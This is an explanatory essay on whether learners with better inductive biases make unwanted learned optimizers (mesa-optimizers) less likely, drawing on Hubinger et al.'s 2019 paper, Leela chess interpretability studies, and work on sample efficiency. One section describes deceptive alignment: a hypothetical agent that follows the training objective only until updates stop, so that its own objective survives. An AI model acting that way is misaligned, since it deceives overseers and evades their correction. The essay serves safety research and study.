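# Do better inductive biases make unwanted learned optimizers less likely by reducing training?

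## The argument and its four premises

A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a machine-learning model that has learned its own search procedure during training. It generates possible actions or plans, compares them, and chooses its output based on the comparison. AI safety researchers worry about such models because the objective they use to compare options may not be the one the developers intended. One hope for avoiding them is to use learners with better inductive biases, or built-in assumptions, which reach the same skill with less data and computation. If internal search takes long training to form, these learners should have less opportunity to develop it.

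### How training selects a model

The developers of a neural network do not write its behaviour by hand. They choose an architecture, which fixes the kinds of computation the network can perform, and leave open a very large set of numbers, the weights. They also choose a training objective: a loss that falls, or a reward that rises, as the network's outputs improve. Gradient descent does the rest. The network starts with random weights and produces outputs for a batch of examples. The loss function scores those outputs, and the gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Each weight then takes a small step the other way:

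$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands or millions of times.

Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes the arrangement as two algorithms, using a Pac-Man player as the example. The inner algorithm reads the pixels and outputs moves. The outer algorithm, gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it tends to play better. Programmers wrote only the outer one, and its edits depend almost entirely on how the inner algorithm's moves score. Developers often add some pressure on the internals, such as a penalty on large weights, but Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe that kind of selection as very coarse. Training therefore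 does little to distinguish between two networks that make the same moves through quite different computations.

### What counts as an optimizer

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues is the main source for the idea of a learned optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, which the system itself explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through settings of the weights, and so does a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves. An ordinary image classifier generally does not, because although training optimized it to make few errors, it labels a picture by computing an answer without such a search.

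In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan gives two counterexamples to a simpler definition based on results, under which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity ends up much higher than it would without the system. The first is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than if the cap were absent. The cap is a rigid object that searches for nothing; the search happened earlier, when a designer looked for a shape that would hold water in. Filan credits this example to Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, and grants that it is not decisive, because one could exclude anything that is easier to describe as a piece of rigid material than as an optimizer. The second counterexample, the liver, is harder to exclude. Without a working liver Filan would earn no money, and it is difficult to imagine what the organ could do to raise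 Filan's bank balance much further, but it seems wrong to call the liver an optimizer of bank balances.

These cases favour defining an optimizer by its mechanism, but researchers then cannot tell from a network's behaviour, however good, whether it is an optimizer. They have to look for search inside it. Filan, reviewing the post later, knew of no definition that would let someone determine from a system's workings whether it is an optimizer.

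A learned optimizer is a trained model that meets the definition of an optimizer because training found a search procedure that helped with the task, whether or not anyone intended it to. The whole network implements the procedure, and Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a small agent inside it. The usual alternative is a collection of heuristics, which are stored rules that map situations to outputs without comparing alternatives. A few such rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a model trained on that game doesn't need to search.

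Machine-learning engineers also use "learned optimizer" to mean an update rule, itself trained on sample tasks, for training neural networks, as in *Celo2* (2026). Such a rule is trained specifically to optimize. In this report, the term means a model that was trained for some task, which could be anything from playing a game to predicting text, and that does the task by optimizing because training happened to produce that method. This kind of model is called a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because it sits one level below the ordinary training process, whereas a meta-optimizer sits one level above it.

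### Why the objectives can differ

A learned optimizer introduces a second objective. The training objective is the loss or reward by which training selects a model, and the learned objective is the criterion the model's own search uses to score options. Hubinger and colleagues call these the base objective and the mesa-objective. Developers write the training objective, but under ordinary training they have no direct way to set the learned objective.

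The 2019 paper puts the relation between the two in a pair of equations, on the simplifying assumption that the model finds the best policy for its own objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{train}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{learned}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

The model searches for a policy π, its way of acting, that scores well on the learned objective. Training selects the weights θ by how well that policy scores on the training objective. The learned objective affects this selection only through the behaviour it produces, so any learned objective that produces good behaviour on the training tasks will score well.

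The paper's example is an agent that learns to get through mazes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to a blue door, fail altogether and wander, or navigate competently to a red object. The last outcome is the one that worries people, because the agent's skill has carried over to the new maze without the intended objective.

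Adding a few blue doors to the training data would fix the maze example. Hubinger and colleagues give another example in which the problem remains even though the data show what is rewarded. A button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay reveals that the reward comes from the light rather than from the button. But an agent that searches for ways to press the button and an agent that searches for ways to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can, so selection on behaviour cannot separate them. Because many objectives fit any given set of training tasks, Hubinger and colleagues expect most learned optimizers that do well in training to have an objective that diverges from the training objective outside those tasks. This is a counting argument, and it leaves open which of the many objectives a real training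 process tends to find.

The familiar analogy is biological evolution. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness but produced people who plan for food, company and comfort and who sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use the comparison but say they do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. It shows that a selection process can produce an optimizer whose aims differ from what the process selects for, but it is little evidence of how often gradient descent will do so.

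The red-door agent behaves well in training because of a coincidence of colour, whereas a deceptively aligned model does so deliberately, to keep an objective that differs from the training objective. The 2019 paper illustrates deceptive alignment with a small grid that an agent crosses five times. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's learned objective is to reach corner B on as many of the five runs as possible. The weights are updated only after the first two runs, and going to B on either of them leads to an update that replaces the agent's objective with A. If the agent heads for B at once, it gets there only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it gets there three times, so following the training objective at first is the better plan for reaching B.

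The example assumes that the agent knows all of this. Hubinger and colleagues presented deceptive alignment as a hypothetical. They think it requires a model to have an objective that extends across updates to its weights, to understand to some degree that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and to expect that the threat of modification will eventually go away.

### Two worries in the word "unwanted"

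Learned optimizers pose two separate risks. The first is that search arises when nobody intended it. A developer who expects a collection of heuristics may instead get a system that optimizes and takes extreme actions well outside its intended job. The second is that the search optimizes for the wrong objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem.

Either can occur without the other. A developer might welcome a maze agent that plans its route, but not one that plans its route to red objects. A model might also be unwanted even if its learned objective matches the training objective perfectly. Training objectives are often crude measures of what people want, and a model that pursues a crude measure by inventive search, in situations nobody foresaw, could do more damage than a set of stored rules that merely did well on that measure in training. The paper suggests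 that in such cases the best outcome may be no learned optimizer at all.

"Unwanted" covers two worries: that a learned optimizer forms at all, and that it has a bad objective. The argument from efficiency is mainly about whether search forms. It is less relevant to which objective the search would have, and a learner that produced fewer optimizers, but ones with worse objectives, might be no improvement.

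### From "daemons" to the 2019 paper

The idea predates the term "mesa-optimization". *Mesa-Optimization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, traces a similar idea to a 2003 mailing-list thread by Wei Dai, and then to an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that probably dates from 2016. That article, Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, starts from the claim that heavy optimization pressure on a system can turn it into an optimizer. Yudkowsky called the result a daemon, so humans, for example, are daemons of natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word "daemon" in 2019 because of its anthropomorphic overtones.

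The older article, on Arbital, is also the source of the hope about efficiency. Under its proposal, at least one of several conditions should hold wherever anyone applies optimization pressure. One is that the pressure is known to be too weak to create a daemon. Another is that the solution space is too restricted to contain one, as with a small three-layer network without recurrence. Shorter training looks like a way to move towards the weak-pressure condition without giving up the skill.

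The amount of training still matters in recent versions of the worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger recalls a presentation from early 2024 that gave a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from doing enough outcome-based reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long horizons. In that estimate, the kind of task matters as well as the amount of training.

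### The argument

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A network that applies the same filter at every position in an image, for example, has a bias towards treating a shape alike wherever it appears, and need not learn about cats separately for each corner of the picture. With that term in hand, the hope comes to this:

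1. Better inductive biases let a learner reach a given level of competence with less training.
2. Less training gives internal search less chance to form.
3. The better biases do not themselves make internal search likelier.
4. Developers do not spend the saved training elsewhere, before or after.

Therefore, at a given level of competence, better inductive biases lower the risk of an unwanted learned optimizer.

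If all four premises hold, then of two equally skilled models, the one that needed less training is less likely to contain an unwanted learned optimizer, though it still could. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski criticizes the habit of treating the 2019 paper's arguments for expecting learned optimizers as if they covered every way one could arise, so that blocking those routes would remove the problem.

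Premise 1 concerns computation and sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) gives a recent example, comparing transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. On tasks that require tracking a changing state, the amount of data needed grows much faster for transformers than for recurrent networks as the sequences lengthen and the number of possible states increases. The premise would be false if such advantages faded at scale, so that learners with better biases needed as much training as other learners to become highly competent.

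Premise 2 assumes that search is a complicated mechanism that gradient descent has to build in small steps, so fewer steps give it fewer chances to do so. This assumption would be refuted by evidence that search forms early in training, or that it appears when a model reaches a given level of skill, however little training that takes.

Premise 3 depends on what the biases are. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of one part of their 2019 paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues suggest that a preference for solutions with short descriptions favours learned optimizers and that a preference for solutions that run quickly disfavours them. "Better" in premise 1 means only better for learning, and doesn't specify which of these preferences a given architecture has. Refuting premise 3 would require showing that the preferences that make a learner efficient also shift it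 from stored heuristics towards search.

The "before" in premise 4 refers to where good biases come from. Engineers may think of them, or they may come from an outer loop, which is an optimization process, such as evolution or automated architecture search, that designs or tunes the learner. With an outer loop, some of the training has moved rather than disappeared. Byrnes thinks human design is the likelier path to very capable systems, though in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* he expects hard inner alignment problems on either path. The "after" refers to what developers do with a learner that reaches its target early. They can stop, or they can keep the original budget and train to a higher level of competence. If they keep training, a comparison at the old level no longer describes the system they release. Premise 4 fails if finding the biases takes as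 much optimization as they save, or if developers use the freed budget for more training.

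## Telling internal search from stored heuristics

Researchers need to recognise search inside a network before they can test whether less training makes it rarer. A model searches internally if it forms candidate actions or plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and chooses its output based on that evaluation.

A lookup table does not search. For chess, it would list a move for every position, and playing would mean looking up the current position. A bundle of heuristics needs far less storage because each rule covers many positions. One rule might favour any knight move that attacks two pieces at once, based only on the geometry of the board. When several rules apply, the bundle may add up their scores and pick the highest-scoring move, much as an image classifier scores every label and picks the highest. This looks a little like search, but neither system predicts what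 would happen next, so the definition of search excludes them mainly by requiring that options be evaluated by their consequences.

A neat, general algorithm inside a network is not necessarily a search, because some algorithms reach the right answer without comparing options. Gauss-Jordan elimination solves a set of linear equations by adding multiples of one equation to another until each unknown stands alone, and it never tries a candidate solution. Small networks trained on modular addition also learn to calculate their answers without searching.

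Good chess play is also not enough to show internal search. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) sorts 84 chess studies by the parts of reasoning each examined, and does not count strong moves alone as evidence of look-ahead or planning.

### Are heuristics enough?

In the forum version of their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which explores moves, the replies to them, and so on. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thought that a very large bundle of heuristics could play chess well, given enough capacity and training. He claimed more generally that heuristics suffice for any level of performance, even if adding a hand-written search would improve the result. One of the paper's authors replied that the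 difference was one of degree, since heuristics do pretty well and adding optimization does better.

Another commenter offered a counterexample, a two-player game that starts with an empty string. On each turn a player adds an A or a B to the end, and the hash function SHA-256 then replaces the string with its hash, which looks random. Player 1 wins if the string's first bit is 1 after ten turns. Changing one letter scrambles the whole output, so there is no known rule of thumb for choosing the better letter. The obvious way to play well is to compute the hashes for the possible continuations and compare them.

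Shah accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, which Shah did not yet know how to define. The game is also less decisive than it appears. Starting from an empty string, there are only 1,024 possible sequences of ten letters, so a table could store perfect play. The commenter's other version, with one player and a random starting string, rules out such a table if the strings are long enough. Even so, most tasks that developers care about are full of regularities that heuristics can exploit, unlike hash functions, which cryptographers designed to leave no shortcuts.

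Another comment described a child who started each new logic puzzle game with trial and error and a lot of backtracking. The child later came to recognise solutions at once, then returned to trial and error when the puzzles changed. This is only an analogy for gradient descent, but if networks learn in a similar way, more training on a fixed set of tasks could replace search with heuristics, which is the opposite of what Premise 2 assumes.

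The 2022 forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that gradient descent will probably find something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics than a search. Human programmers tend to look for the shortest program that solves a problem because their own time is scarcer than the computer's, and that program is often a search. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of a network whose number of steps and memory are already fixed, so any steps and memory the network uses to generate and compare options are unavailable for computing a good answer directly.

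The argument allows for exceptions, such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit. Heuristics have little advantage there, so training may well produce search. The argument is also compatible with goal-directed systems that do not compare candidates. A thermostat represents a desired temperature and acts on the difference between that and the current temperature, and gradient descent might select for more elaborate systems of this kind.

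Several commenters objected. One expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to make search much more efficient. The author agreed that search is a continuum, ranging from enumerating actions and evaluating their consequences to mapping inputs straight to actions. Another objection was that the post defined search too narrowly. On the broader definition, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, a search process takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that scores well on it. Enumeration is just the brute-force way to do this, and people working on hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies. The author replied that this definition would include Gauss-Jordan elimination.

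Part of this disagreement is about the definition of a word, but the argument about computation holds under either definition. Each candidate a network evaluates takes computation, so a network that evaluates a few well-chosen candidates is more plausible than one that evaluates thousands. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, another forum post, likewise recommends looking for a messy stack of heuristics with search-like abilities. It compares this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation.

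The 2022 post expresses the least certainty about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. AlphaZero combines a hand-written search with a network that proposes moves. The post expresses doubt that the network searches internally, but notes that it is trained to imitate the results of a search. Researchers have examined whether such networks search internally most closely in Leela Chess Zero, an engine with the same basic design.

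### Looking inside the Leela network

In normal play, Leela's network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that explores promising lines of play and returns most often to those that go well. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without this search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move in a single pass. Played this way, it still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, so any look-ahead behind that strength must happen inside the network.

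The network is a transformer with 15 layers. After every layer, each of the board's 64 squares has its own list of numbers, called activations. Components called attention heads carry information from one square to another. Because each square has its own activations, researchers can look for which squares hold information about a future move.

Jenner and colleagues needed chess positions that heuristics alone were unlikely to solve. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept the about 22,500 that a stronger version of Leela solved and a weaker version could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

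Jenner and colleagues tested this with three methods. One is activation patching, which measures whether information at a particular place in the network affects the output. The experimenter runs the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, for instance with one piece added or removed, then runs the original puzzle again with the activations of one square at one layer replaced by those from the altered position. If the correct move becomes less likely, that place held information the network needed. The researchers chose alterations that changed the strong network's output but barely affected the weaker one's, to pick out more than simple heuristics.

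Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting it to zero, to find out what depends on it. Each attention head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much each square draws on every other square. In one head in layer 12, Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in that head together had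 a much smaller effect.

Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. This suggests the network uses those heads to compute what a piece would do after it arrives.

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain a piece of information by training a small separate model, the probe, to predict it from them. Here the probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information, so the patching and ablation results matter more.

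All three methods gave evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which is what they would call search. They also selected unusually hard positions. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

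### How far ahead, and along how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves (the seventh is the player's own fourth). Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they were poor, though still better than on a random network. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified also carried information back from these later moves.

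Cruz then tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two good continuations that the network rated about equally likely. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line, which interferes with the network's prediction of how that line continues, often raised the odds of the first move in the other. This is what one would expect if the network forms candidate moves and chooses between them by evaluating what follows. It is the best evidence that Leela does some internal search.

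However, this search is patchy. The main head mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's landing square, and less in other patterns. When the three moves landed on three different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Probes could partly recover the squares of the opponent's replies, but patching found no direct role for them. An ordinary tree search would have to take those replies into account. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

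In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how a newer Leela network handles candidate moves. They broke the network's computation into features, which are patterns of activity that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "a rook defends this square". For each position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two lists overlapped by about 7% on average, and by under 2% in positions where the network strongly favoured one move. The network seems to process its leading candidates in parallel, whereas a tree search visits one line after another. A set of heuristics with different rules for different moves would naturally use separate features too, so this result is weaker evidence of search than Cruz's.

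### Correct moves that the network does not play

Even where look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They identified the network's preferred move after each layer by removing the later layers' contributions and passing the result to the output stage. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after an intermediate layer but no longer did by the final layer. Using selection rules like those of the 2024 study, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves in the winning line a probability above 50%, which excluded lines it could not follow.

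Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing tests on these positions and found much the same patterns as in solved puzzles. This counts against the possible explanation that look-ahead had failed in these positions and the intermediate layers were right by luck. The third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Patching and ablation had somewhat smaller effects, partly because the model gave the correct move less probability to begin with.

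The positions suggested another explanation. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The researchers scored each layer's preferred moves using concepts from an older version of the Stockfish chess engine, such as king safety and threats, and found that late layers increasingly favoured safe play.

To test whether this preference caused the failures, they steered the network by adding a fixed direction to its activations while it ran. This direction reduced the weight the network put on countering the opponent's threats. Steering at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

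The result is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. It is a less reliable measure of how often the network had already found the answer, because with steering the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Aggressive moves are often correct in puzzles, so a more aggressive network will solve some of them whether or not it had found the answer earlier.

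The training objective was not the cause either. Leela's developers train the network to match how often the outer search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training on these positions would have favored that move. Such positions probably never came up in training, and the network applied a habit that works in ordinary games.

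Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in the newer network. In one position, it assigned a probability of 28.8% to a queen move that was immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. Switching off a feature that detects the player's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the queen move's probability to 90.6%. The researchers attributed the initial low probability to an excessive weight on defence. This is a single case, but mate in one requires very little look-ahead.

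### What Leela means for premise 2

Search in Leela varies in how many moves ahead it reaches, how many lines it compares and how often it decides the output, whereas Premise 2 considers only whether search forms. Less training might reduce any of these quantities without preventing search, or might change how often heuristics override it. A useful test of the premise would have to measure these quantities at different points in training. The Leela studies examined finished networks, and the layers in which a move appears or disappears are steps in one computation, so they don't show when look-ahead developed during training.

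Leela is also a favourable case for finding search, because chess rewards calculation and the network learned from the output of a search program. Leela shows that gradient descent can produce look-ahead in a network that nobody built to test the idea, but not how often this happens on tasks where planning helps less. Agents trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban add only one more case.

Finding search would not show that a model pursues a goal, either. Besides proposing moves, Leela's network estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network preferred. A system that chose moves to maximise its own estimate of winning would have solved nearly all of them. To attribute a learned objective to the network, researchers would need to identify the criterion that ranks its candidate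 moves and show that the same criterion governs its choices in unfamiliar positions. The Leela experiments have traced some of the look-ahead but have not isolated such a criterion.

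## Inductive bias, sample efficiency and where the saved training goes

Leela's network learned during training to look ahead. Premise 1 is that a learner with better biases would need less training to play equally well, and Premise 4 is that developers would not use the saved training elsewhere. Researchers can check both premises without looking for search inside a network, by measuring how much training a bias saves and finding out what developers do with the saved training.

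### A bias as a prior over functions

A trained network computes a function f from inputs to outputs, for instance from chess positions to moves. Many functions fit any finite set of training examples but disagree on other inputs. One way to make an inductive bias precise is to treat it as a prior P(f), which gives every function a weight, where the weights sum to at most one. Among the functions that fit the data, the bias favors those with more weight.

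The Occam bound relates this prior to the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a function is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it gets n randomly drawn examples all right is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) uses this step for a learner that treats all functions alike. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains how to treat them unequally: the learner accepts a total probability δ of being misled by its sample and gives each function a share of it, P(f)δ. Setting e^(−εn) equal to that share and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all n examples satisfies

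$$\text{error}(f) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}$$

For a target error of 0.01 and δ = 0.01, a function with a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ gives a numerator of 69.3 + 4.6, so about 7,400 examples are enough. With a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the numerator is 13.9 + 4.6, and about 1,850 are enough. Each doubling of the weight reduces the number needed by about 69.

The guarantee holds only if the weights are fixed before the learner sees the data. The weights add up to at most one, so giving some functions more weight leaves less for the rest. A bias that reduces the number of examples needed for one task therefore increases the number needed for another.

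The bound depends on which function a network learns and not on how the network computes it. A network that searches for chess moves and an enormous table of stored moves could compute the same f, and the bound would be the same for both. If P(f) is the chance that randomly chosen weights compute f, it is a sum of two parts:

$$P(f) = P(f \text{ by search}) + P(f \text{ by other means})$$

A better bias could increase either part. The bound therefore supports Premise 1 but is not evidence for or against Premise 3, which depends on whether biases such as a preference for simplicity favour the first part or the second.

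### Simple targets and complex ones

To test whether a bias itself helps a network, researchers have to vary the bias and keep the rest of the network the same. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this by drawing the network's random initial weights from a bell curve and varying the curve's width. In the type of network they used, a wider curve weakens the preference for simple functions.

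In their main task, networks learned functions that take seven bits and return one. Such a function has 128 possible inputs. The researchers trained each network on 64 of them until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. They measured a function's complexity by how far its list of 128 outputs could be compressed.

The networks with the strong simplicity bias made far fewer errors on simple targets than those with the weak one, but both did badly on very complex targets. The researchers also considered a learner with no bias, which picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training examples and does no better than chance.

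Even under the "weak" bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This was still not enough to favor simple functions overall, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Unless each function's probability roughly halves with each bit, complex functions are more likely in total. The strongly biased networks came close to that rate.

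Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with two small sets of images, one of 1,000 handwritten digits and one of 5,000 photographs. Weakening the bias increased the error. When they made the digit task more complex by corrupting up to half of the training labels, the advantage of the stronger bias shrank.

This is good evidence for Premise 1 in small networks, since the architecture and the data stayed the same and only the bias changed. But the researchers compared errors after a fixed number of examples and trained every network until it fitted all of those examples, so their results are about data efficiency and provide little evidence about how many training steps a bias saves.

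A stronger preference for simplicity is not always better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for new activation functions, the nonlinear functions that a network's units apply to their inputs. They found little improvement over existing functions for image classification. For data in tables, predicting numbers and some algorithmic tasks, they found functions that made networks more accurate by letting them learn more complex solutions. Neither strengthening nor weakening the preference for simplicity would therefore improve a learner on every kind of task.

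### Examples, steps and computation

"Less training" can mean fewer examples, fewer updates to the weights, or less computation. Premise 2 is mainly about updates, because gradient descent builds mechanisms by updating weights. Reducing one of these measures does not always reduce the others. A network can go over the same thousand examples hundreds of times, which takes little data but many updates. Averaging the gradient over more examples at each step can reduce the number of updates without reducing the computation.

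*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. Suppose a short computer program generated the labels in a dataset. A learner could try every program in order of length and keep the first that fits. For programs of ten characters from an alphabet of 128, the prior weight of each is 2⁻⁷⁰, and by the Occam bound only about 5,300 examples are needed at the error and confidence used above. This learner needs few examples and makes no weight updates, but there are about 10²¹ programs to try, which is too many to run in practice.

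Gradient descent can need many more examples than enumeration on some tasks, such as parity, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Singhal and colleagues prove that for a simplified form of gradient descent, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of possible subsets. For enumeration, it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

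The paper's own method tries to combine the advantages of both approaches. A pretrained language model looks at the examples and proposes programs, and the method selects the one with the fewest errors on held-out examples. It often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples without updating any weights. By two of the three measures, this is hardly any training. However, the language model was useful only because of its pretraining, which the count of 200 examples doesn't include.

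For language models, the best evidence is about computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained modern transformers and LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before transformers, at a range of sizes. They measured how much computation each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

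The advantage grew with scale instead of fading, as Premise 1 requires. But the tests used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the estimates for modern systems extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Most of the other design changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than a factor of two each, and all of them together saved less than a factor of ten. The large savings came from one change of architecture, mostly in large training runs.

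Which architecture has the better inductive bias also depends on the task and the measure. The 2026 study of "induction bias" found that recurrent networks need much less data than transformers to learn to track a changing state. On ordinary text, transformers reach the same performance as recurrent networks with much less computation.

### Where a bias comes from

Engineers designed the transformer by hand. An inductive bias can also come from meta-learning, in which an outer training loop adjusts a learner so that it picks up new tasks quickly.

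McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, used this method on artificial languages, each with its own rules for dividing words into syllables. The outer loop searched for good starting weights. It trained a copy of the network from the current starting weights on 100 examples from one language, then measured the copy's errors on 100 new examples from the same language. It changed the starting weights in the direction that would have reduced those errors, discarded the copy and moved on to another language.

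After 100 examples of a new language, a network with the resulting weights gave exactly the right output 98.8% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the same network with random starting weights. The randomly initialized network needs roughly 20,000 examples to learn such rules, according to Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*.

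That is a two-hundredfold saving if one counts only the last stage. But the outer loop used 20,000 languages with 200 examples each, or four million examples in one pass. Meta-learning saves 19,900 examples per new language, so it reduces the total data used only after about 200 new languages.

For Premise 4, it matters more that the final model starts from the weights the outer training produced. If long training gives search a chance to form, search could form during the outer loop and be in place before the model sees the first of the 100 examples. Keeping the final stage short would then not prevent it. The same applies to a pretrained language model that someone adapts to a new task with a few hundred examples.

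An architecture passes on much less, because it fixes what kinds of computation are possible but each new model starts from random weights. So it matters whether the useful biases can be built into the architecture or have to be stored in the weights. Bencomo and colleagues tested this by meta-training 430 models of four common types. One task was to recognise handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets, choosing among 20 characters after seeing five examples of each.

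| Architecture | Random starting weights | Meta-learned, all training alphabets | Meta-learned, ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Simple layered network | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

With random weights, the convolutional network performed far better than the transformer, because it applies the same filters across the whole image and the transformer has no such assumption built in. Meta-learning closed most of this gap. On an easier task, learning simple concepts such as "red and striped", meta-learning removed nearly all the performance differences between architectures.

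The results in the last column of the table suggest that architecture still matters. When the outer loop used only ancient alphabets, the transformer lost over a third of its accuracy and the convolutional network lost about a twentieth. In a third task, which involved remainders after division, the outer loop used divisors up to 20 and the test used divisors from 21 to 40. Every architecture failed badly on the test. Bencomo and colleagues conclude that starting weights can often override the architecture, but that large differences between architectures remain when a task is very different from those in the outer loop.

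### Will people design the learner?

Premise 4 would be in doubt if most future gains in efficiency came from outer loops. People who expect such gains usually argue by analogy with evolution, an outer loop that produced the human brain, which learns quickly from little data.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes gives reasons for expecting people to design the learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes argues against a specific scenario for how artificial general intelligence might arise, in which an automated search does most of the design work and finds a learning algorithm that is a black box to the programmers. Byrnes does not object to automated searches that tune a few settings of an algorithm people wrote.

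One argument is that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms are a poor fit because they can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on a few general principles that people can work out.

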